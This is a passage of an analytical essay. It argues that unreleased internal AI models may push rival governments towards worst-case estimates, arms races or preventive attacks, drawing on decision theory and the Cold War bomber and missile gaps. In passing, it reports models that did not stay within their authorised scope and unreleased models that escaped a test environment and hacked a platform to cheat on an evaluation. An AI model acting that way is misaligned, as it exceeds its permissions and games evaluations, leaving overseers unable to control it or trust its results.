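# Worst-case planning against a rival's unseen AI models

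## Internal AI models and what a rival government does not know

Some of the most capable AI models at any given time are hidden from the public. Companies usually use a new model internally before selling access to it, and some models never go on sale. A foreign government can test the models a company sells, but it has to estimate the capabilities of the others from leaks, company statements and espionage. Intelligence services had the same problem with bombers, missiles and weapons laboratories during the Cold War, and they sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated their rivals. The fear is that hidden AI models will lead governments to overestimate their rivals, and that they will then enter an arms race or attack a rival's AI programme before it matures.

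### From training to release

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text and code. More training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward whenever its result passes a test. Staff measure what the model can do and what harm it could cause, and at some point they begin to use it for their own coding and research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this step internal deployment and defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The developer may then give access to a few chosen customers outside the company, and later release the model generally. In practice these stages can overlap, because developers keep modifying a model while their staff are using it.

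A rival government sees mainly the last step, public release, when it can open an account and run its own tests. Even then, the model it tests may be weaker than the one the developer has. Stix and colleagues point out that the internal version may run with different safeguards and wider permissions, and that staff may use it for work outsiders never see, such as building the next model. On the steps before release, they quote the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments."

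Developers have ordinary reasons to keep a model internal. Testing takes time, and some models may be too dangerous to sell. Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold a model that speeds up AI research, since selling access would give competitors the same help. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) expected this commercial reason to grow.

### Unreleased models in 2026

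In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, withheld a new model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The commentator thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that open access would have given attackers unknown vulnerabilities in essentially all major software. Anthropic instead gave the model to cybersecurity firms through Project Glasswing so that they could fix the vulnerabilities first. thezvi took the company's word for the danger because, with so many large firms taking part, a bluff would have been exposed quickly. A rival government knew that the model existed and roughly what it was good at, but could not run it.

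On 14 August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed an internal model previously unknown to outsiders, "Model 2", which was stronger than the company's best known model, Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used both models heavily for coding, autonomous multi-step tasks and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. If so, a secret model can be a routine by-product of research, and its existence does not by itself imply a strategy. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 nevertheless used the phrase "privately hidden nuclear weapon" in the headline of *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), although the article itself called the improvement unspectacular.

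The public learned of OpenAI's unreleased models mostly through their work in mathematics. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) noted on 8 September that the company had used one to produce a resolution of the problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and that it was in a dispute with other mathematicians over credit. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company published the manuscripts, from the same model, on 6 October. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

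Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope its operators had authorised. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A foreign analyst who counted only releases would have seen GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November, with nothing in between.

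What outsiders know about internal models also becomes outdated quickly. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an unreleased research version of Claude that had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but had improved a long-standing bound related to it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. By 24 November, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) had reported that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of it. That report is a single line in a news story and can't replace mathematicians' judgement of the proof. Still, an estimate based on the August result would have needed revising within four months.

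The same article is the broadest evidence that a gap exists. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI held unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had sold, and that people inside both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and many of them are worried, which may affect how large they say the gap is. OpenAI has also published evidence of a gap in at least one field. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that an internal research model matched or beat specialised software on many protein-design tasks.

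### How long, and how far ahead

No one has measured well how long AI models are used internally before release. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney) puts the interval at "months" but does not give a series of dated cases. For some models, public dates give only a minimum. On 14 August, Axios described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an upcoming model whose release the company was slowing because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) dates the start of the rollout to 3 September. The model therefore existed at least twenty days before its first customers had it, and probably much longer. Anthropic does not intend to release Model 2, so that model has no interval to measure.

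Disclosure is also delayed. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August edition covered events only up to 15 July. A model that entered internal use on 16 July could therefore go about seven months without an official mention.

The hidden lead is the distance, in months of progress, between a state's best internally used model and its best publicly known one. It is separate from how long a model has been in internal use. Model 2 gives a rare chance to estimate one company's share of that lead, but the estimates differ. Model 2 scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on AECI, a composite index of capability, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* converts that gap to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers,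 Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for the earlier Mythos Preview. thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2's lead, because Anthropic built the model for internal work and may not have bothered with general skills, and that it was several releases ahead for such work. A reader with 186 pages of the developer's own report can defend either "one month" or "several releases", so a foreign intelligence service with less information will have a wider range of estimates.

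In November OpenAI made its position easier to judge by publishing its internal figures for log-perplexity in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the striking mathematical results began with a model at about 0.76. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads off the graph a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. By publishing that further gap, OpenAI disclosed part of its hidden lead.

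Pachocki acknowledged that the log-perplexity figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. But log-perplexity covers only pretraining, and most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages, as thezvi observes. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. Microsoft could publish a comparable figure because it had OpenAI's test set and used the same tokens. Anthropic had published none, and thezvi thought a plausible reason was the rules on what a newly listed company may say, but a foreign analyst might easily read its silence as concealment.

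### When a hidden model helps to build the next one

A hidden lead can grow. If a company's internal model speeds up the research that produces its successor, the company pulls further ahead of those without the model. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic on this basis. The lead's growth depends on the difference between the help the leader gets from AI and the help its rivals get. In an invented example, a leader whose internal model makes research run 1.5 times as fast does 18 months' worth of unaided work in a year. A rival with only public models, running at 1.2 times, does 14.4 months' worth, so the lead grows by 3.6 months. If the leader had released the model and the rival had been able to use it equally well, the lead would not have grown, however large the speed-up.

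The strength of the effect is uncertain, and the best figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, 2026). People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work that Claude leads also does not measure how much faster the work goes. Anthropic's August risk report was more restrained about speed, saying that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). A doubling is one of the triggers for a risk threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, as 新智元 explains.

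OpenAI similarly attributed the steep improvement in its 2026 pretraining results mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal. One of the models involved, GPT-6.2 Astra, is on public sale. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes it as the company's first public system with a "high" rating for its ability to accelerate AI development. Rivals who can buy access also get some of that help. A foreign government can reasonably worry that an AI lead will help its holder advance even faster, but the published evidence does not show a lead growing beyond rivals' reach in this way.

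### Capability, intention and control

A rival's analyst has to distinguish three unknowns. One is what the hidden model can do, which even its developer may be unsure of. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the independent AI testing organisation METR, found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it judged that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. In August Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A rival that stole the company's internal assessment would therefore still be uncertain about what the model can do.

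The second unknown is how the state will use the capability. Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities for defenders to patch or for attackers to exploit, and its test scores would be the same either way. In April, thezvi hoped that the US government would not take over the model for offensive use. A foreign government has to decide how much to rely on such a hope.

The US government may not control a frontier model, or even know it exists, because American frontier models belong to private companies. Delaney and Acharya described US policymakers in 2025 as "flying blind" about internal systems, with government evaluations depending on the companies' consent. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the government was trying to disentangle itself from Anthropic's products. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that after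 the November disclosures Greg Casar, a member of Congress, demanded that the public hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. The companies have also lost control of their models at times. In July unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. A foreign intelligence service that assumes the US government directs whatever American companies build could mistake such an accident for policy, or believe the government has a weapon that no official has seen.

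### From estimate to attack

An intelligence estimate is a service's judgement of what a rival has or will have, ideally with a range and a probability. A planning figure is the rival capability that a government chooses to prepare for, and it may be higher than the most likely value. Suppose a service thinks a rival's hidden lead is most likely three months, with a one in ten chance that it exceeds a year. A cautious government might prepare for the full year. This can be sensible, and is called worst-case planning: preparing for the most dangerous capability that the evidence does not rule out. Threat inflation is presenting the year as the likely value, or as a known fact, which makes the threat look greater or more certain than the evidence supports.

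A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a preemptive attack is made in the belief that the rival is about to strike. Sabotaging a data centre because its owner might be unbeatable in two years would be preventive. Disabling it because a cyberattack from it seems hours away would be preemptive. Fear of a hidden lead is mainly a motive for preventive attacks, because the fear is about what the lead may become.

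The argument that hidden models endanger peace starts with developers keeping their best models internal, which leaves a rival's intelligence service with a wide range of estimates of what those models can do. Caution or politics pushes the estimate that reaches decision-makers towards the top of that range. Their government responds by racing, and the other side sees this and races too, a pattern scholars call the security dilemma. Eventually one government concludes that it is about to lose for good and that attacking now is better than being at the other's mercy later. Any of these steps may not happen. An intelligence service may miss a hidden programme instead of exaggerating it, a government may have other reasons to arm or may prefer to bargain, and a would-be attacker has to find the programme it fears.

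## How uncertainty raises a cautious estimate

A government preparing for a rival's hidden lead has to decide how long a lead to plan for. If it plans for too short a lead, the rival may surprise it with a capability it can't defend against, while planning for too long a lead wastes money and may alarm the rival. A government that worries more about underestimating the lead should plan for a longer one than it expects, and the less it knows, the larger the margin it should add. Secrecy can therefore raise the planning estimate even when there is no new evidence that the rival is ahead.

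### The best single figure

Forecasters describe this trade-off with a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each possible error. Gneiting (2011) sets out how the best single forecast depends on that rule in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best forecast is the mean. If it grows in proportion to the error and equally in both directions, the best forecast is the median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. If it grows in proportion to the error but faster in one direction, the best forecast is another quantile, such as the 0.9 quantile, which has a 90 per cent chance of being at least as high as the true value.

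The derivation is short. Let each month of underestimation cost k and each month of overestimation cost 1. Let F(q) be the probability, on the planner's own beliefs, that the true hidden lead is at most q months. Now raise q slightly. If the true lead is above q, which has probability 1 − F(q), the planner saves k for each month added. If the true lead is below q, which has probability F(q), the planner pays 1 for each month added. Raising the figure is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

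k × (1 − F(q)) = F(q), which gives F(q) = k/(k + 1).

The best figure is therefore the k/(k + 1) quantile, which is the median when k = 1 and the 0.9 quantile when k = 9. At k = 9, the planner accepts a one in ten chance that the true lead is longer than the estimate. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) derive the same result for economic forecasts in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*.

Suppose a planner's median for the hidden lead is six months and k is 9. Suppose also that the planner's beliefs follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and suits a quantity that can't be negative but could be very large. The log standard deviation, σ, measures the planner's uncertainty. The planning figure is then 6 × exp(1.28σ) months, because 90 per cent of a standard bell curve lies below 1.28.

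| σ | Range with an 80 per cent chance of containing the true lead (months) | Most likely value | Median | Planning figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.1 to 8.8 | 5.5 | 6 | 8.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 to 12.9 | 4.2 | 6 | 12.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.7 to 21.6 | 2.2 | 6 | 21.6 |

The planning figure more than doubles while the median stays at six months. The most likely value falls, because a wider lognormal distribution with the same median peaks at a lower value. In the bottom row, the planner prepares for a lead about ten times the most likely one, and is right to do so given those costs. If the most likely value, rather than the median, had been held at six months, the planning figures would have been about 9.6, 18.6 and 59 months. A developer that stopped publishing test results could move a rival's planner from the top row to the bottom one without making any progress.

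How fast the margin grows with uncertainty depends on how the harm varies with the error. For beliefs that follow a bell curve, Christoffersen and Diebold find that the margin above the mean is proportional to the standard deviation. They also work out a case in which the harm from underestimating grows roughly exponentially, which might suit a planner who thinks a rival's short lead is a nuisance and a long one a catastrophe. In that case the margin grows with the square of the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the margin.

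Christoffersen and Diebold also consider a forecaster who always adds the same margin, one suited to average uncertainty. When uncertainty is low enough, this forecaster does worse than one who adds no margin. Similarly, a government that set its margin while a rival was secretive, and kept it after the rival opened up, could do worse than if it had added no margin.

Caution raises an estimate only if the planner thinks underestimating is worse than overestimating, and the size of the increase depends on k. With k = 3, the planning figure in the bottom row would be 11.8 months instead of 21.6. If overestimates were three times as bad as underestimates, greater uncertainty would lower the figure, and the bottom row would show about 3.1 months.

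According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on the subject, American analysts of the Soviet Union believed that underestimating the worst threat could bring defeat, while overestimating it would only mean paying for too much insurance. Garthoff objects that they treated Soviet forces as a fixed quantity and almost never considered that Moscow might be reacting to American forces. If a high planning figure leads one side to build more and the other side responds, the overestimate does harm beyond the wasted money. The true k is then lower than the planner believes, and so is the right planning figure.

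### When a search finds nothing

A planner can try to reduce the uncertainty by looking for evidence, but a search that finds nothing may reassure very little. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent probability that a rival has made a secret breakthrough. The service searches, using methods that never produce a false alarm, and finds nothing. If d is the probability that the search would have detected a real breakthrough, Bayes' rule gives the remaining probability as

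0.2 × (1 − d) / [0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8].

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has an unreleased model, then looks for signs of one and finds none. If the search had a 70 per cent chance of detecting such a model, the estimate should fall to 0.06/0.86, or 7 per cent. If the chance of detection was only 10 per cent, the estimate should fall only to 0.18/0.98, or 18 per cent, and the analyst has learned almost nothing. American radar in Turkey could detect Soviet missile tests, but an unreleased model can run entirely inside its developer's data centres, so the chance of detecting it may be closer to 10 per cent than to 70.

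Repeated searches help if they are independent. Eleven independent searches that all found nothing, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, would bring the probability down to about 7 per cent. But if a company keeps its research models from its whole sales department, eleven informants there are not independent, and an analyst who counts them as separate searches will be reassured too easily.

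Analysts sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat a rival's silence as evidence of a breakthrough. By Bayes' rule, it is evidence only if a rival with a breakthrough is more likely to go quiet than a rival without one. If companies with a breakthrough go quiet 90 per cent of the time and other companies 60 per cent of the time, silence raises the probability of a breakthrough from 20 to 27 per cent. If both go quiet equally often, for legal or commercial reasons, the probability stays at 20 per cent. This makes Anthropic's silence about its log-perplexity hard to interpret.

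### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Analysts could dispute the starting figure of 20 per cent. One might defend 5 per cent and another 40, with no track record to show which is better. Decision theorists call this ambiguity and have proposed several rules for choosing under it. A table of invented costs shows how much the rules can differ.

| | Rival has a breakthrough | Rival has none |
|---|---|---|
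| Wait | 90 | 0 |
| Race | 50 | 20 |
| Attack | 40 | 40 |

A government that accepts the 20 per cent figure can compare the expected losses, which are 18 for waiting, 26 for racing and 40 for attacking, so it waits.

Under the maximin rule, a government chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results here are 90, 50 and 40, so it attacks. The rule does not use probabilities, so the government would attack even if it thought the chance of a breakthrough was one in a million, as long as the evidence did not rule it out.

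In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler developed a rule that falls between these two. It explains a well-known puzzle about two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability can explain this, because anyone who thought red unlikely in the second urn should be glad to bet on black there. Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that these people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value within the set.

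Suppose the government considers every probability of a breakthrough from 5 to 40 per cent. Over that range, the highest expected cost is 36 for waiting, 32 for racing and 40 for attacking, so it races. With these costs, it waits if the top of its range is below one third, races if the top is between one third and two thirds, and attacks if the top is above two thirds. A wider range pushes the government towards drastic action even if its best guess stays at 20 per cent, much as a larger σ raised the planning figure.

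Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions behaves as if following this rule. The distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, which requires that a person who is indifferent between two options find a mixture of them at least as good as either. The proof does not determine how wide the set of probabilities should be. Two governments with the same evidence could satisfy every condition and still choose differently because one considers a wider set.

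*Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives a stricter test, under which one option is objectively better than another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. With a range of 5 to 40 per cent, racing is objectively better than attacking. Neither waiting nor racing is objectively better than the other, since waiting does better at 5 per cent and racing does better at 40. A divided group of advisers could use the test to agree to reject an attack, even if they still disagreed about the other options.

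Under minimax regret, another rule that needs no probabilities, the government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen option and the loss from the option that would have been best had the truth been known. Waiting has a regret of 50 if there is a breakthrough and 0 if there isn't. In the same two cases, racing has a regret of 10 or 20, and attacking has a regret of 0 or 40. The government therefore races, because racing's maximum regret of 20 is the smallest.

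So the same table can justify waiting, racing or attacking. The maximin case for attacking also fails once the table includes more of what could go wrong. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival might end in nuclear war. If that counts as a loss of 1,000, it becomes the worst result of attacking, and the maximin choice becomes racing. But racing could also end in nuclear war if it frightened the rival into striking, and so could waiting if a breakthrough made the rival reckless. Once all three options have the same worst result, maximin can't separate them. The choice then depends on how likely each disaster is, which maximin ignores. Someone who argues that a government must attack because it has to assume the worst is usually assuming the worst about the rival's model but not about the war.

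### When a hedge becomes an error

A planner can reasonably prepare for 12.9 months as a hedge while believing that six is the middle value. But it is a mistake to report such a cautious figure as the most likely value, as happened with some American estimates during the missile gap of the late 1950s.

This error can grow as the figure moves through a government. Suppose an analyst with σ = 0.6 reports 12.9 months without explaining that it includes a margin. A defence planner mistakes the number for the median. The planner then applies the same margin, which would be reasonable for a median, and arrives at 27.9 months. Under the analyst's original beliefs, the chance of a lead that long is about one in 200. Preparing for it would make sense only if underestimates were roughly 190 times as harmful as overestimates, which nobody in the government believes.

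Garthoff writes that American Cold War estimates contained both "most likely" and "worst case" judgements, and that nobody directly asked which of the two American policy should address. He regards that as a question for policymakers. Intelligence officers sometimes answered it for them by leaning towards the most plausible worst case.

The British government's assessments of Iraq show the same problem. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes the Butler Report, a 2004 review of the intelligence. The Butler Report found signs that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which was responsible for the government's central assessments, had estimated Iraqi capabilities on a worst-case basis that was "not always declared as such". When the committee did not declare this, ministers could not correct for the margin it had added.

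The Butler Report was much more positive about the committee's nuclear assessments, which considered alternative explanations and openly corrected earlier mistakes. On chemical and biological weapons, it found that the committee considered fewer alternatives and applied a different burden of proof to Iraq's declarations. These programmes were harder to assess because they can use ordinary industrial materials. Iraq also had a record of deception, but an assessor who discounts every reassuring statement has no way to lower the estimate.

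The "one-percent doctrine", associated with US Vice President Dick Cheney, holds that a government should respond to a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic threat as if it were a certainty. As a rule for action, this could be a hedge, although an extreme one that treats missing a real threat as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* criticises a similar confusion, "I can imagine it so therefore it is certain", in which people go from acting as if the threat were certain to believing that it is.

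Officials can also misjudge probabilities without intending to hedge. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated how likely it was that statements about military, political and economic affairs were true. Statements they considered 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time, while those they considered 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time.

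Overconfidence of this kind can lead an official to overestimate a rival if he is too sure that an ambiguous sign reveals a breakthrough, but it can also make the planning figure too low if he assumes too narrow a range. In the example above, a planner who uses a σ of 0.3 when it should be 0.6 will prepare for a lead of 8.8 months and expect a one in ten chance of a longer one, when the real chance is about 26 per cent.

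Another of Friedman's findings is clearer evidence of inflated estimates. He gave officials opposite versions of the same question. Some estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to two such questions should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 pairs of questions, the totals averaged 110 per cent, and 244 were above 100. Officials tended to believe whichever statement they were reading. An analyst asked to estimate the chance that a rival has a secret breakthrough may therefore give too high an answer just because of how the question is worded.

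Friedman suggests only that this bias may contribute to threat inflation. His surveys captured quick intuitions, while a formal estimate goes through more review. He also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. The bias is well established among individual officials, but it is less clear how much of it reaches a finished estimate.

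### Blame for misses and false alarms

Analysts also have their own careers to consider. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm to an analyst's career and a missed threat does k units. If p is the probability of the threat, the expected harm is k × p from staying silent and 1 − p from warning. Warning is better for the analyst's career whenever p is above 1/(k + 1). With k = 9, the threshold is 10 per cent. In the earlier example, such an analyst would stay silent after the search that left a 7 per cent chance of a breakthrough but warn after the one that left 18 per cent, although neither search found anything.

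After the failure to find Iraqi weapons, the security news site OODA Loop (2004) described analysts' incentive to overestimate threats. If a threat turned out to be smaller than forecast, policymakers would be relieved, and if it turned out to be real, nobody could accuse the analysts of another intelligence failure. Analysts had already been blamed for missing India's nuclear tests, North Korea's progress on a three-stage missile and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in OODA Loop's account they overcorrected. The Soufan Center similarly observes that nobody wants to be held responsible for failing to warn of an attack. Both sources are commentary on analysts' motives, which is weaker evidence than a study of what happened to the careers of analysts who were wrong.

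Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, give reasons to doubt that agencies are always blamed for the same kind of error. Critics attacked American agencies for failing to connect the available clues before September 2001, and then for connecting too many in Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle in which an agency criticised for a miss lowers its threshold for warnings. The resulting false alarms give it a reputation for crying wolf, so it raises the threshold again and risks another miss. An agency that has recently raised a false alarm might therefore underestimate a rival's hidden lead.

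Moving the threshold for a warning does not make an agency better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. Tetlock and Mellers describe two forecasters who are equally good at distinguishing unstable governments from stable ones. The one who warns at faint signs catches more crises but raises more false alarms than the one who waits for strong signs. Better methods or information would let both catch more crises with fewer false alarms, but blame only pushes them from one kind of mistake to the other. Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to measure accuracy separately from judging which mistake is worse. For a hidden AI lead, agencies would then report the range of likely values and leave the margin to the officials who decide how much risk to accept.

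An intelligence service can be blamed for a false alarm only if the alarm is shown to be false. After the invasion of Iraq, investigators could search the country for the reported weapons. A service that wrongly warns of a hidden AI breakthrough may never face such a test. If the rival later releases a disappointing model, the service can say that a better one is still secret. A service that misses a real breakthrough has no such excuse once the rival releases or uses the model. The incentive to overestimate may therefore last longer for hidden models than it did for Iraq's weapons.

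## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1954 to 1961

In the 1950s American intelligence raised two false alarms about Soviet long-range weapons. During the "bomber gap", analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 or 800 heavy bombers by the end of the decade, but it had about 200 at most. During the "missile gap", they forecast that it would have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the early 1960s, but in the middle of 1961 it had four ICBM launchers.

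The US government has since declassified many of the National Intelligence Estimates that contained these forecasts. The CIA drafted them, and the State Department and the armed services either agreed or put their dissent in footnotes, so the documents show how the figures changed and who objected. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, which reprints several of them with a commentary, describes how little information the analysts had. The Soviet police made ordinary espionage very difficult, and foreigners could see almost nothing of the country's bases, weapons and arms factories. New weapons appeared at public parades, but the Soviet government decided what the foreign observers there would see.

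### Ten bombers over Moscow

Most Soviet bombers of the early 1950s could reach the United States only on one-way missions, so American analysts watched closely for a heavy bomber that could make the round trip. They first saw one, a four-engined jet they called the Bison, at the May Day parade of 1954. At a Moscow air display the next year, the Soviet air force seems to have flown the same ten Bisons, probably all that existed, around the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some planes are always out of service, analysts estimated that 20 in the air could mean up to 40 in all. In July 1955 the Soviet Union also showed three of a second heavy bomber, the turboprop Bear, which seemed to be in regular production too.

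The forecasts then rose sharply. In 1954 the agencies had expected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they expected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by the same date.

The 1956 estimate described its evidence as incomplete and sometimes fragmentary, so it also relied on judgments about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. It assumed that they would consider it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces. It expected no Soviet ICBM before 1960 or 1961, which left aircraft as the main means of attack, and it concluded that the Soviet Union would put a substantial effort into building long-range bombers. The estimate warned that the resulting figures could not be held with confidence, and that Moscow might decide to concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

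The next forecast, in 1957, was that the Soviet Union would have 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. The agencies had counted about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in service in January 1956 and the same numbers that October. To grow from 75 planes to 800 in time, the Soviet Union would have had to add about 16 a month. The agencies thought its aircraft industry could do this if it used more of its factories for heavy bombers, but they had no evidence that it was doing so.

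The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that Bison production had stayed at roughly two or three a month for some time, while a force of 500 required more than ten a month. To reach 500, factories making other aircraft would have to switch to Bisons soon, and all of them would have to work at close to their best possible rate. He proposed a range of 180 to 500 Bisons and 240 to 300 Bears. The lower figures showed what current production would yield, and even these turned out to be too high.

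Refuelling was another problem with the forecast. The agencies calculated that 500 Bisons would need about 350 tankers to refuel them in flight, but they knew of no Soviet tankers in production or service. They doubted that Soviet industry could build that many tankers as well as the bombers, and guessed that the Soviet Union would have about 150. The Army's intelligence chief thought the need for tankers was another reason to expect fewer bombers.

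By 1958 the agencies had largely corrected the error. They believed that Soviet factories had built about 85 Bisons and 50 or 60 Bears, and that Bison production had almost stopped. They forecast 100 to 200 heavy bombers and tankers for mid-1960. Soviet planners had apparently been disappointed with both aircraft, since the Bison lacked range and the Bear was slower and flew lower. The planners were also making good progress with missiles. The Soviet Union eventually built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

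The CIA commentary credits the correction to better analysis and to new sources, including the first photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane. It does not separate the effect of the photographs from that of the other evidence. The 1958 estimate relied heavily on individual factories' output. Analysts had identified one plant making Bisons, where production peaked at three or four a month in the summer of 1957, and they were reasonably confident that there was no other. The Army had used this kind of evidence in its footnote a year earlier.

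### Sputnik and the first missile forecasts

In March 1957 the agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM, but they believed it was, and thought the first ones could be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. They also thought it could put a satellite into orbit in 1957. Both judgements were good. The Soviet news agency announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957, and Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* dates the first Soviet ICBM's combat duty to January 1960.

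Sputnik caused alarm in the United States, and the Gaither report added to it that November. President Eisenhower had commissioned the secret review to get a second opinion on how to improve warning of a Soviet attack and better protect civilians from one. The press was soon discussing the report, and the journalist Chalmers Roberts covered it under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival".

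In December 1957 the agencies moved their forecast to an earlier date. They now expected the Soviet Union to have its first ten ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could have 100 about a year after that, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. They wrote that the programme had an extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. The Air Force was then forecasting 500 by 1960.

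The drafters had arbitrarily defined a "substantial" ICBM force as 500 missiles, without evidence that the Soviet Union planned to build that many, and then worked out how quickly it could do so. They also wrote that the Soviet Union would seek a substantial force as rapidly as possible, so a reader would reasonably conclude that it was going to build 500 missiles.

The agencies had seen very few tests. By August 1958 they had counted at least four, and possibly six, flights of about 3,500 nautical miles. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an official history written for the CIA by Parkinson and Potter, describes how a panel of outside experts tried to judge the programme from its rate of testing. In November 1958, after ten tests, the panel expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been only 15 more, and it concluded that the programme was moving at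 a "deliberate" pace. It also concluded that the Soviet Union would deploy no more than 400 to 500 ICBMs, which could be operational by late 1962.

The panel was much better at describing the missile than at forecasting how many the Soviet Union would have. It correctly estimated that the SS-6, the first Soviet ICBM, weighed about 500,000 pounds and carried a 6,000-pound warhead. But it assumed from the continued testing that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely. The SS-6 was a good rocket, but it was impractical as a weapon because its fuel had to stay extremely cold, so crews could not keep it in the missile for long, and each launch site needed a great deal of equipment. Soviet leaders deployed only four launchers and waited for a more practical missile, the SS-7.

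Meanwhile, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country already had large numbers of the missiles. He announced in February 1959 that it had organised mass production of them, and in November that a single factory had made 250 in a year. Parkinson and Potter report that a CIA paper of June 1959 presented the claim of mass production as fact.

### From "could" to "would"

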